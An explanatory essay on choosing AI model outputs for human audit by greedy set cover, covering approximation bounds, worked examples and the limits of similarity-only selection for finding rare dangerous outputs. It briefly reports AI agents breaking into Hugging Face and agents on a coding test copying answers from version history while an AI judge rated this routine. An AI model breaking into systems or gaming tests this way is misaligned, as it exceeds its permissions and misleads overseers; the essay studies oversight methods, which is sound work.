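# Choosing representative model outputs for human audit by greedy set cover: what similarity alone can guarantee

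## Reading a few outputs to judge many

Auditing an AI model by its outputs means reading what the model has produced and judging whether any of it is harmful. An output can be an answer to a question, a single action by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), or the transcript of a whole task. Models produce far more outputs than people can read, so one option is to have an algorithm pick a small set such that every other output closely resembles one in the set. An auditor reads the set and extends the verdict on each output to those that closely resemble it. A standard way to find such a set is greedy set cover, which repeatedly adds the output that represents the most outputs not yet represented. Researchers used it to pick typical examples from data sets well before large language models existed.

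AI models produce far more transcripts than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one transcript in a million. Testing exercises produce fewer transcripts, but reading them all is still hard. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers a single exercise on hacking puzzles that produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel.

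Companies use AI systems to read the outputs of other AI systems, but the AI readers can make mistakes too. In July and August 2026, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, more than seventy per person per day, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents and did not catch some of the agents' errors for some time. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which agents on a coding test copied the answer from the project's version history. An AI judge rated such a step as routine until the researchers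 gave it a report of the problem. People therefore still have to read some outputs themselves, and they need a way to choose which ones.

### Distances, neighbourhoods and covers

To pick representatives, an algorithm needs a measure of how alike two texts are. The usual source is an embedding: a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that a computer can compare texts by distance or angle. The list has the same length however long the text is. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), for example, each step of an agent's work becomes 768 numbers. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as arrows from a common origin. For lists u and v,

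cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v).

The similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, here 0.04.

The log is the finite collection of recorded outputs from which the algorithm chooses. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has a log of six replies, and a crude embedding represents each with only two numbers, so that each can be drawn as an arrow on paper. Replies A, B and C explain refunds and point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees. D and E concern delivery times and point at 60 and 70 degrees. F is about a broken zip and points at 130 degrees. The auditor sets the radius ε, the largest distance at which one output counts as standing for another, to 0.02. Arrows 10 degrees apart have a distance of 0.015, within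 the radius, and arrows 20 degrees apart have a distance of 0.06, outside it. An output's neighbourhood consists of all outputs in the log within ε of it, including itself. B's neighbourhood is therefore A, B and C, while A's contains only A and B.

A representative is an output that the auditor reads in place of the rest of its neighbourhood, and coverage is the share of the log that lies within the radius of at least one representative. Reading B alone gives coverage of 50%. Reading B and D covers five of the six replies, about 83%, which is a partial cover. Adding F brings coverage to 100%, a full cover. Greedy selection picks B, D and F in that order, though it could equally well pick E instead of D second.

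Full coverage means little unless the auditor knows the radius. If the auditor raises ε to 0.7, D, a reply about delivery times, covers the whole log alone, including the replies about refunds and the zip.

### How teams choose what people read

*FinTagging* (2025), a test set built from company filings, follows the scheme almost step by step. A rule-based program had linked 261,457 numbers in the filings to 3,953 official accounting concepts, too many links for people to check. The researchers took up to a fixed number of items from each company, then greedily added whichever item covered the most concepts still missing, and ended with 928 sentences and 1,021 tables. Two junior analysts and one senior analyst reviewed these. The annotators agreed with each other 96% of the time, and the researchers took the outcome as "strong evidence for the reliability of our automated annotation pipeline".

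This is the simplest case of judging unread outputs by the ones people have read. Unlike in the scheme above, an item covered the concepts it contained, so no embedding or radius was needed. The 96% measures how often the annotators agreed, so it may include entries they agreed were wrong.

Adobe faced the same problem with an AI assistant for marketers. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* that labelling every answer became unfeasible as traffic grew. They now embed each question together with its answer and use a greedy algorithm to choose a subset for human annotators. The algorithm is related to greedy set cover but has a different target. It chooses a few items and weights them so that their weighted embeddings add up to nearly the same total as the embeddings of the whole log. This target is sensible if, as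 they assume, the severity of an error is a linear function of the embedding plus noise. On answers that annotators had already labelled, 300 chosen this way estimated the share of each type of error as accurately as 415 drawn at random.

Many teams group outputs first and look at a few from each group. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers embedded 12,704 comments that AI reviewers had written on scientific papers and sorted them into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that arranges points around a chosen number of centres. To identify each group's topic, two researchers looked at its most characteristic words and the five comments nearest its centre. Those fifty comments are probably enough for naming ten topics, but they would be weak evidence that none of the 12,704 contained a serious error, and the researchers did not use them for that.

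In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) warn that clustering results depend on the chosen features and settings, and they recommend keeping some randomly chosen records in every review batch.

### Estimating a rate and finding a case

An auditor may want to know how often a model does something, or whether it does it at all. These questions are easy to confuse because the auditor answers both by reading a selection of outputs, but a selection that works for one can be useless for the other.

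Anthropic has built separate tools for measuring how common a behaviour is and for finding instances of it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates scenarios and measures how often, and how severely, one behaviour occurs across them. Anthropic compares it with Petri, an earlier tool that scores many behaviours at once to flag concerning instances. Financial auditors make the same distinction. They use discovery sampling to learn whether a set of records contains at least one case of, say, fraud (AccountingTools, *Discovery sampling definition*). A clean sample supports only the claim that the error rate is below a threshold the auditor set beforehand, not that it is zero.

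Researchers score a selection method differently for estimation and for finding. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) study estimation in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* They ask whether a chosen part of a test set leads to the same evaluation of text-generating models as the whole, and conclude that about 70% of it is enough. Zhong and colleagues measure finding, by counting how many agent actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour.

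Adobe's experiment tested estimation, since it measured the error in the estimated proportions. Yet in its public account of the work, Adobe promises to discover critical issues "without missing rare but high-impact problems". The experiment doesn't support that promise, because the method could miss every strange answer that is one among thousands and still score well. Such an answer barely changes the total that the algorithm tries to match, and missing it barely changes the estimated error rates.

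People looking for rare cases usually use extra information. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) set out to measure what share of real violations an automated scanner caught. The team expected violations to be rare, so instead of drawing transcripts at random, they aimed for 25 that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not from each benchmark. They still had trouble collecting 100 confirmed violations. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends reading rare but critical categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations, at a higher rate than their share of the log. Flags and categories provide information about an output besides its position, whereas greedy set cover on embeddings, like any similarity-only rule, uses only the distances between outputs.

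### A log of 10,000 outputs

In a larger example, a log holds 10,000 outputs in 90 groups. Two outputs lie within the radius of each other exactly when they belong to the same group. The log contains 17 dangerous outputs, meaning outputs that the auditor would judge seriously harmful on reading them.

| Number of groups | Outputs in each | Outputs in total | Dangerous outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 12, all inside one group |
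| 30 | 60 | 1,800 | none |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 5, forming one whole group |

The auditor has time to read 50 outputs, or 90 with a longer deadline. Each neighbourhood is exactly a group, so any member represents its group as well as any other. Reading 90 outputs, one from each group, gives full coverage. With 50, the best choice is one output from each of the 50 larger groups, which gives 98% coverage.

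In real logs, neighbourhoods overlap, as those of A, B and C did, and some outputs fall between groups. The clean layout here favours the method, so a messy log can't explain any failure.

Estimating how common dangerous outputs are is also different from finding them. Dangerous outputs make up 0.17% of the log. An auditor who read 50 outputs, all of them safe, and reported a rate of zero would be off by only 0.17 percentage points. That is an excellent estimate for many purposes, but the auditor would not have found any of the dangerous outputs.

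### The inference and its premises

*Ordered Semantically Diverse Sampling for Textual Data* (Tiwari, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of how to avoid running an expensive language model on a whole data set. It proposes choosing a small diverse subset, solving the task on that subset, and "lifting" the solution to the full data. In an audit, the solution to be lifted is a verdict of safety.

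1. Greedy selection finds a nearly best cover. For a given number of outputs read, no other choice would cover much more of the log.
2. What the cover leaves out does not matter.
3. Outputs within the radius of each other get the same verdict.
4. The log contains the kinds of output that the model will produce.

Conclusion: if the representatives are safe, the model is safe.

Premise 1 is a mathematical claim, and mathematicians have proved bounds that make "nearly best" exact. It concerns only how efficiently the selection covers the log, not whether any output is dangerous. A less efficient selection would leave more of the log uncovered, so the argument would rely more on premise 2.

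The argument doesn't need premise 2 when the cover is full. It depends heavily on premise 2 when the cover is partial, and people often grant the premise in passing. In a worked example, *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) clusters an agent's answers into a group of 58, a group of 37 and three answers that resembled nothing else, which "were treated as negligible". The pipeline in *Beyond Sentiment* (2026), which turns customer reviews into business advice, ranks groups of reviews by size and takes one representative from each of the largest. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, which discards any group below a minimum size to protect users' privacy. These choices suit their purposes, since a business wants to hear its customers' main complaints and a small group of conversations might identify someone. An auditor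 looking for a rare dangerous output has neither reason to ignore small groups. The log of 10,000 includes a dangerous group of 5 to test this premise.

The group of 400 outputs tests premise 3 because its twelve dangerous outputs share a neighbourhood with 388 safe ones. Researchers tend to start by assuming something like this premise. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* justifies its method on the ground that nearby records of agents' work "reflect similar agent behavior". Even if that is right, it isn't enough for an audit, because two behaviours can be similar in most respects and differ in the one that makes the second harmful.

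Together, premises 1 to 3 would show only that the 10,000 outputs in the log are safe. We also need premise 4 to conclude that the model is safe, because it will go on answering new people and taking on new tasks after the log ends.

We also assume throughout that the auditor correctly judges every output they read, so they can miss a dangerous output only by not reading it. Real readers are less reliable. Maharaj and colleagues found their severity scale so subjective that they split it into a series of simpler questions and had experts settle disagreements.

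## What greedy set cover guarantees

Premise 1 of the audit argument, that greedy selection finds a nearly best cover, rests on two proved bounds. For a full cover, greedy selection uses at most a known multiple of the smallest number of representatives needed. When the number of representatives is fixed, it covers at least 63% as much as the best possible set of that size.

Both bounds come from a more general setting that has a list of items and a list of sets of those items. Set cover is the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item. Maximum coverage is the problem of choosing a fixed number k of sets that together contain as many items as possible. In an audit, the items are the outputs in the log and the sets are their neighbourhoods, so choosing a set means reading the output at its centre.

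### The algorithm

Greedy selection works the same way for both problems, except for when it stops.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of outputs, and list each output's neighbourhood.
2. Mark every output as uncovered.
3. For each output, count the uncovered outputs in its neighbourhood. This count is the output's gain.
4. Pick the output with the largest gain, breaking ties in any way, and mark its whole neighbourhood as covered.
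5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no uncovered output remains, or until the number of picks reaches the auditor's limit, k.

In the shop assistant's log of six replies, B starts with a gain of 3, F with a gain of 1, and the other four with gains of 2. After the algorithm picks B, the gains of A, B and C fall to 0 and those of D, E and F don't change, so it picks D or E next.

A log of 10,000 outputs has about 50 million pairs, which a computer handles easily. Step 3 recounts every gain after every pick, but most of this recounting is unnecessary. Gains never rise as the algorithm covers more of the log, so an old count is an upper limit on the current one. If an output's fresh count is at least as large as every other output's old count, no other output can have a larger gain, and the algorithm can pick it without recounting the others.

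### How many representatives a full cover takes

Let m be the size of the largest neighbourhood, and let H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Greedy selection provably finds a full cover with at most H(m) times as many representatives as the smallest full cover. H(m) is roughly the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58, so it grows slowly. It is about 2.9 when m is 10 and about 7.5 when m is 1,000.

Chekuri's lecture notes *Covering Problems* (2018) prove this by giving each pick a weight of 1 and dividing that weight equally among the outputs the pick newly covers. If a pick newly covers four outputs, each gets 1/4. Every output gets a share exactly once, so the shares add up to the number of picks.

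The members of any neighbourhood of t outputs can be listed in the order the algorithm covered them. Just before it covered the first member, all t were uncovered. Picking the output at the centre would have covered all t, so the algorithm's pick covered at least t new outputs, and the first member's share is at most 1/t. Just before it covered the second member, at least t − 1 were uncovered, so the second share is at most 1/(t − 1). The same reasoning applies to each later member, down to the last, whose share is at most 1. The shares therefore add up to at most 1/t + 1/(t − 1) + … + 1 = H(t), which is no larger than H(m).

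Every output is in at least one neighbourhood of the smallest full cover. If that cover has N representatives, the shares of all outputs in the log therefore add up to at most N × H(m). The shares also add up to the number of greedy picks, so greedy makes at most N × H(m) picks, which proves the theorem.

*Verified Approximation Algorithms* (2021) contains a proof of this bound written for a proof checker. The proof also works when outputs take different amounts of time to read, as transcripts do. The algorithm then picks the output with the largest gain per minute of reading, and the shares divide minutes instead of picks. The total reading time is at most H(m) times the minimum.

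In the log of 10,000 outputs, the largest neighbourhood has 400 outputs, and H(400) is about 6.57. The smallest full cover has 90 representatives, one for each group, so the theorem guarantees that greedy selection needs at most 591. It actually needs only 90 because the groups do not overlap, so covering one group does not affect the picks for the others.

### A case where greedy selection loses

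When sets overlap, greedy selection can make a first choice that leads to a larger cover than necessary. Chekuri gives a family of examples, and a small one has 14 items arranged in two rows of 7. Each row is a set. The columns form three more sets: a block of 8 items (four columns), a block of 4 (two columns) and a block of 2 (one column). The two rows cover everything, so the best cover uses two sets. The gains at each step are as follows:

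| | Block of 8 | Block of 4 | Block of 2 | Each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pick | **8** | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Before the second pick | 0 | **4** | 2 | 3 |
| Before the third pick | 0 | 0 | **2** | 1 |

Greedy selection picks the block of 8 first because it covers one more item than either row. Each row then has only 3 uncovered items left, so greedy selection picks the block of 4, and then the block of 2. It uses three sets, although the two rows would cover every item. Adding larger blocks widens this gap. With twelve blocks there are 8,190 items, and greedy selection uses twelve sets while two rows are still enough.

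Neighbourhoods in a log can have this structure. Suppose the 14 items are outputs, and the log has five more outputs, one at the centre of each of the five sets. These five are all within the radius of one another. The centre of the block of 8 then has a gain of 13, and the centre of each row has a gain of 12. Greedy selection again starts with the block of 8 and selects three outputs, although the centres of the two rows cover all 19.

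### How much a fixed number can cover

Most auditors have a limit on what they can read, so the bound for a fixed number is usually the more relevant one. It rests on a property of coverage called submodularity, which means that a pick adds less, or at least no more, when the auditor has already made other picks. Write f(S) for the number of outputs that a set of representatives S covers. Then f is submodular if, whenever T includes everything in S and perhaps more, and j is any output not in T,

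f(S with j added) − f(S) ≥ f(T with j added) − f(T).

Among the six replies, C has a gain of 2 when the auditor has read nothing, 1 after they have read A, and 0 after they have read A and B. Coverage is also monotone, so an extra pick never reduces it.

Let OPT be the largest number of outputs that any k representatives can cover, and call the difference between OPT and the number covered so far the gap. At the start, the gap is OPT. At any later point, the k representatives of the best choice must between them cover at least as many uncovered outputs as the gap, because together they cover OPT. At least one of the k must therefore have a gain of at least 1/k of the gap. Greedy selection picks the largest gain available, so each pick shrinks the gap by at least a factor of 1 − 1/k. After k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, and greedy selection has covered at least

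(1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × OPT.

This factor is 100% for one pick, 75% for two and about 70% for three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, as k grows. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the result for every monotone submodular function more than forty years ago (Chakrabarty and Cote, 2023, *A Primal-Dual Analysis of Monotone Submodular Maximization*).

If a fast approximate search finds, at each step, an output with at least 90% of the largest gain, the same argument still guarantees about 59% of the best possible coverage.

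Ties can also affect the result. Khorasanian (2026), in *CAGE*, works through an example with eight items and four sets in which two sets tie for the first pick. Taking the one listed first gives a coverage of 6 after two picks, while the other would have given 7, the most possible.

A limit on reading time is harder to handle than a limit on the number of outputs. Suppose the auditor has 60 minutes. One output takes a minute to read and covers 2 outputs, and another takes all 60 minutes and covers 100. Greedy selection by coverage per minute picks the short one first, which leaves too little time for the long one. Khorasanian's basic version guards against this by also considering the single best output that fits the budget. Chakrabarty and Cote credit Khuller, Moss and Naor with the first algorithm that restores the full 1 − 1/e guarantee for such budgets.

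In the log of 10,000, the best 50 representatives cover 9,800 outputs. The 1 − 1/e bound guarantees that 50 greedy picks cover at least about 6,195 outputs, and the exact factor for k = 50 raises this to 6,231. Greedy selection actually covers all 9,800, or 98% of the log, because it first takes one output from each group of 400 and then one from each group of 60.

### Why no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more

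Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better on every possible input than the greedy method's guarantee of a factor of 6.57, or a loss of 37%. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

For maximum coverage, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share above 1 − 1/e unless P = NP. That would mean that efficient algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that appear to have none, which few computer scientists expect. For full covers of n items, Feige showed, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for any fixed ε > 0 (here ε is not the radius). Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, proved the same limit assuming only P ≠ NP. According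 to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), they did so by proving a weaker form of a conjecture on which Moshkovitz had based an earlier argument.

Feige's construction helps explain why the limit matches what greedy selection achieves. The sets come in groups of k, and each group divides the items into k equal parts, so choosing a whole group covers everything. Sets from different groups overlap as if at random, so each covers only about 1/k of the items still uncovered, the same rate at which the gap shrinks in the greedy proof. Feige arranges the groups so that finding a whole one requires solving a hard logic problem. An efficient algorithm is therefore left with sets from different groups, and k of those cover only about 1 − 1/e of the items.

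These results concern arbitrary sets, whereas an audit uses neighbourhoods. That restriction alone doesn't allow a better guarantee. If any pattern of "similar" and "not similar" is possible, choosing neighbourhoods is the dominating set problem from graph theory, and Feige notes that the same ln n threshold applies to it.

The problem can be easier when the outputs lie in a space with few dimensions. If each output were a single number, the auditor could find the smallest cover exactly by starting with the lowest uncovered output, picking the highest output within the radius of it, and repeating. In the plane, finding the smallest cover is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would imply P = NP. But when all the radii are equal, efficient algorithms other than the greedy one can get within any fixed percentage of the smallest cover.

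Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where geometry helps much less. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022) proved in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* that maximum coverage with balls of equal radius is NP-hard, by showing that balls in enough dimensions can reproduce any pattern of overlapping sets. Their proof uses as many dimensions as there are balls, so it doesn't settle the case of 10,000 outputs in 768 dimensions, but an auditor would still be unwise to rely on the geometry.

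### Checking a cover against the data

These limits describe the worst case. After running the greedy algorithm on a particular log, an auditor can compute a much tighter bound for that log.

The simplest such check is that the best possible coverage with k representatives is at most the coverage already reached plus the k largest remaining gains. If we add the best set of k representatives to the greedy picks one at a time, each adds no more than its current gain, by submodularity. The combined set therefore covers no more than the stated total, and the best set alone covers no more than the combined set. Chakrabarty and Cote give this proof.

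Suppose the auditor could read only 20 of the 10,000 outputs in the log, and greedy selection covers 8,000. The 20 largest remaining gains are each 60, so no choice of 20 could cover more than 8,000 + 20 × 60 = 9,200. The greedy cover therefore reaches at least 86.9% of the best possible, compared with the 63% that the theorem guarantees. With 50 picks, greedy selection covers 9,800 and the largest remaining gains are each 5, so the same calculation gives a bound of 9,800 + 50 × 5 = 10,050. This bound is no help because it exceeds the size of the log, which already implies that 9,800 is at least 98% of the best possible.

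The check is loose because it counts the same outputs many times. For example, all five members of a small group have a gain of 5, but those gains come from the same five outputs. Balkanski, Qian and Singer (2021), in *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization*, developed sharper checks. The simplest amounts to giving each output a weight of 1 divided by the size of the largest neighbourhood that contains it. The outputs in any one neighbourhood then have a total weight of at most 1, so 50 representatives can cover outputs with a total weight of at most 50. To find the most outputs they could cover, the auditor adds up the weights, starting with the smallest, until the total reaches 50. The 8,000 outputs in groups of 400 have a weight of 1/400 each, or 20 in total. The 1,800 in groups of 60 have a weight of 1/60 each, or 30 in total. The total reaches 50 at exactly 9,800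 outputs, so in this log no other choice of 50 representatives can cover more than the greedy cover does.

The size of a full greedy cover can be checked against a lower bound computed from the shares in the proof of the H(m) bound. The smallest full cover has at least as many representatives as the number of greedy picks divided by the largest total of shares in any neighbourhood. In the log of six replies, A, B and C have shares of 1/3 each, D and E have 1/2 each, and F has 1. Greedy made three picks and no neighbourhood's shares add up to more than 1, so every full cover has at least three representatives.

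On real data, greedy selection usually does far better than its worst case. Balkanski and colleagues applied their most refined check to many kinds of large data sets and found that greedy selection almost always reached more than 85% of the best possible value, and often more than 95%. Chakrabarty and Cote designed an algorithm that builds a selection and an upper bound at the same time, and in almost all of their tests greedy selection did as well or slightly better.

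Khorasanian measured how much extra searching could improve greedy selection, using Java programs in which the candidates were software tests and the items were lines of code. With a budget of 5%, improving the greedy selection by swapping picks one at a time covered 27 more lines in one program and took 11 times as long to run. A deeper search covered five more lines in another program and took about 715 times as long. An auditor's time costs much more than a computer's, so the swaps may still be worth making. But there is rarely much left to gain, and premise 1 of the audit argument is well supported.

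### The cost of the last few per cent

The proof for a fixed number of picks also bounds how much stays uncovered as the auditor reads more. Suppose k representatives could cover the whole log. Each greedy pick then covers at least 1/k of the outputs still uncovered, so k picks leave at most 37% of the log uncovered, 2k leave at most 14%, and 3k leave at most 5%. Each additional k picks divides this bound by e, so k × ln(1/δ) picks leave at most a share δ uncovered.

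With k = 90, as in the log of 10,000, the guarantee compares with the actual number of picks as follows.

| Coverage | Picks that are guaranteed to be enough | Picks that greedy selection makes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 145 | 20 |
| 98% | 353 | 50 |
| 99% | 415 | 70 |
| 100% | 514 | 90 |

The last row uses a refinement from Chekuri. Once at most k outputs remain uncovered, k more picks are enough to cover them all, because each pick covers at least one. For this log, the refinement gives a tighter bound than the 591 from the H(m) bound.

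The greedy algorithm does much better than the guarantee in every row, but its returns still diminish. Its first 20 picks cover 400 outputs each, the next 30 cover 60 each, and the last 40 cover 5 each. An auditor who insists on full coverage does 44% of the reading to cover the last 2% of the log. Whether that 2% is worth reading depends on its contents, which none of these formulas takes into account.

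### Choosing between radius, number and coverage

So far the radius has been fixed, but in practice the auditor chooses it, along with the number of outputs to read and the coverage to aim for. For a given log, setting any two of these limits the third. An auditor who wants 50 representatives to cover all 10,000 outputs has to enlarge the radius until some of the 90 groups merge.

Each method fixes two of three quantities (the radius, the number of outputs selected, and the coverage) and lets the third vary. ProbCover (Yehuda and colleagues) fixes the radius and the number, so coverage varies. Farthest-first selection fixes the number and requires full coverage, so the radius varies. Adaptive Coverage Sampling, from *Less is More* (Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues, 2025), fixes the number and a target for coverage, so the radius varies here too.

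| What the auditor sets | What the algorithm finds | Method | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, full coverage | Number | Greedy full cover | At most H(m) times the fewest |
| Radius, number | Coverage | ProbCover | At least 63% of the most possible |
| Number, full coverage | Radius | Farthest-first | At most twice the smallest |
| Number, target coverage | Radius | Adaptive Coverage Sampling | None for the radius |

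ProbCover applies greedy maximum coverage to choosing which images people should label to train a classifier. It was designed for very small budgets, of about as many labels as there are classes. Its justification is a bound on the error of a classifier that gives every image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The error rate is at most the share of images outside the cover plus the share of images whose neighbourhoods contain more than one class. A larger radius reduces the first share but increases the second.

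To balance the two, they take the largest radius at which at least 95% of neighbourhoods contain a single class. They don't yet have labels, so they estimate that percentage by clustering the images and treating each cluster as a class. An auditor who copied this step would assume that outputs in the same cluster are equally safe, which is close to what the audit is supposed to establish.

The k-centre problem instead fixes the number of representatives, k, and minimises the radius, which is the largest distance from any output to its nearest representative. Farthest-first selection starts with any output and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. We can prove by contradiction that the final radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

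Let r be the smallest possible radius, and suppose that after k picks some output X is more than 2r from all of them. Each pick after the first was at least as far from the earlier picks as X was, because the algorithm always takes the farthest output. So the k picks and X make k + 1 outputs that are more than 2r from each other. The best cover has k representatives, so two of these k + 1 outputs must share one. Both are within r of it and therefore within 2r of each other, which is a contradiction. Feige cites a proof by Hsu and Nemhauser that guaranteeing a factor below 2 is NP-hard.

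The last step of the argument requires a metric, a distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One minus the cosine similarity isn't a metric. Replies A and C are 20 degrees apart, which gives a distance of 0.06, but the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.03. The angle itself is a metric, so the factor of 2 holds for angles. For one minus the cosine, the factor can be as large as 4.

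Farthest-first selection can incur the full loss on the six replies. The best three representatives are B, F and either D or E, which leave every reply within 10 degrees of a representative. If farthest-first selection starts at A, at 0 degrees, it next picks F, at 130 degrees, and then D or E. This leaves C 20 degrees from its nearest representative, A, which is exactly twice the best possible maximum distance.

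Farthest-first selection picked the broken zip second, whereas greedy selection picked it last. This is typical, because farthest-first selection doesn't take into account how many outputs a representative stands for. In the log of 10,000, 50 farthest-first picks would come from 50 different groups, but these could be any 50. The picks might cover 98% of the log, or only 8% if they came from all forty groups of 5 and ten groups of 60.

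Yehuda and colleagues regard this as a fault when budgets are small. In one illustration, each method chose 5 points out of 600. Coreset, a labelling method based on the k-centre problem, picked only outliers, while ProbCover picked points from the dense regions. Points from dense regions are clearly better for teaching a classifier what typical images look like, but an auditor searching for something strange might well prefer the outliers.

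Adaptive Coverage Sampling is the closest of these methods to an audit of model outputs, since Tavakkol and colleagues used it to select text written by a language model for training small classifiers. Given a number of samples and a target coverage, the algorithm uses binary search to look for the smallest radius at which greedy selection reaches the target. It tries a larger radius if coverage falls short and a smaller one if it doesn't.

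Binary search works only if a larger radius never lowers coverage. This holds for the best possible selection, because enlarging the radius only adds outputs to neighbourhoods, but it can fail for greedy selection. In the example with two rows, suppose that the block of 8 contained only 6 of its items at a smaller radius. Greedy selection would then pick one row of 7, then the other, and cover all 14 items. If a larger radius restores the block's other 2 items, greedy selection picks the block first, and two picks cover only 12. Tavakkol and colleagues tested for such reversals on a set of handwritten digits and a set of film reviews, and found none.

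They also put two limits on the search. No sample may represent more than twice its equal share of the items to be covered. With 50 picks and a target of covering 90% of the 10,000 outputs in the log, that cap would be 360, so one output could no longer represent a whole group of 400. A sample also may not represent an output whose cosine similarity to it is below 0.707, an angle of 45 degrees. Without this floor, the algorithm could reach any target by making the radius large enough, and they point out that such coverage "is not real". If the algorithm can't reach the target at 45 degrees, it returns the best selection it can make there, with coverage below the target.

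Their classifiers learned best from samples that covered 70% to 90% of the text, and accuracy dropped at full coverage. On all three tasks, a sample of about 10% of the text, chosen to cover 90% of it, was enough to match a classifier trained on all of it. They explain that the uncovered items are typically "outliers or less informative samples", and that leaving them out is partly deliberate, because machine-written training data contains mistakes that a classifier should not learn. An auditor who adopted the same 90% target would choose to leave the oddest tenth of the log unread.

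All four methods use only similarity. A variant by the statisticians Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani also uses class labels, which changes what a cover can show.

### What the bounds compare

Every bound in this section compares one selection with another, and none accounts for how dangerous the outputs are. The H(m) bound compares the size of the greedy cover with that of the smallest full cover. The 1 − 1/e bound compares how many outputs the greedy selection covers with how many the best selection would cover. The factor of 2 compares two radii.

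Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note a similar limit in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, which presents a test of 899 questions across 261 academic disciplines. Experts listed the central ideas and methods of each discipline, an AI judge scored how strongly each candidate question supported each of these, and a greedy algorithm chose questions that together supported as many as possible. The 1 − 1/e bound holds for support as the AI judge scored it. They write that the bound "applies to the proxy, not to population representativeness", so it doesn't establish that the questions represent the disciplines. In an audit, the bound is even further from the goal, because a perfectly representative selection would still be only a means of finding out whether anything in the log is dangerous.

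Greedy selection uses only the distances between outputs, so changing the verdicts would not change its result. If the 17 dangerous outputs in the log of 10,000 were in other groups, or if half the log were dangerous, it would still choose the same 50 outputs and cover the same 9,800, and every bound would still hold. A better algorithm would not help either, because the greedy cover is already the best cover of its size for this log.

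## What class labels do for prototype selection

A version of set cover from statistics uses the items' class labels as well as the distances between them, but it needs data that people have already labelled. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) wanted to give specialists a short list of real examples, called prototypes, that shows what each class in a large data set looks like. Their main data set has 7,291 small greyscale images of handwritten digits from ZIP codes, each labelled with the digit the writer intended. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, counts prototypes among the four main families of methods for explaining a trained model's decisions.

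### Three aims in one formula

For a fixed radius ε, Bien and Tibshirani look for prototypes that

- cover as many items of their own class as possible,
- cover as few items of other classes as possible, and
- are few in number.

These aims conflict. A 7 that looks rather like a 1 might cover many other sevens, but it would cover some ones as well. The method therefore charges for each kind of failure and minimises the total. For each item i, let ξᵢ be 1 if no prototype of its own class lies within the radius, and 0 if one does. Let ηᵢ be the number of prototypes of other classes within the radius. Let α(j, l) be 1 if item j serves as a prototype for class l, and 0 if it doesn't. The method minimises

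Σ ξᵢ + Σ ηᵢ + λ Σ α(j, l)

subject to two conditions for every item i, whose class is yᵢ:

Σ α(j, yᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, summed over all j within ε of i;

Σ α(j, l) ≤ ηᵢ, summed over all j within ε of i and all classes l other than yᵢ.

The total is the number of items left uncovered, plus the number of times a prototype covers an item of the wrong class, plus λ for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1 divided by the number of items, so the number of prototypes only breaks ties.

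The problem splits into a separate problem for each class. The sum of the ηᵢ counts wrong covers item by item, but we can count them prototype by prototype instead. Each candidate prototype for a class then has a fixed weight, which is λ plus the number of items from other classes within its radius. Choosing prototypes for the sevens doesn't change the weights for the ones. For each class, the method minimizes the total weight of the prototypes it picks plus a penalty of 1 for every item of that class it leaves uncovered. Computer scientists call this prize-collecting set cover. A candidate that covers 30 sevens and 4 ones has a weight of 4 + λ, so it is worth adding as long as at least 5 of those sevens are still uncovered.

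### The algorithm with the bound and the algorithm they prefer

Prize-collecting set cover is weighted set cover if we treat leaving an item uncovered as choosing a set that contains only that item and has weight 1. It is therefore just as hard to solve exactly, and Bien and Tibshirani offer two approximate algorithms.

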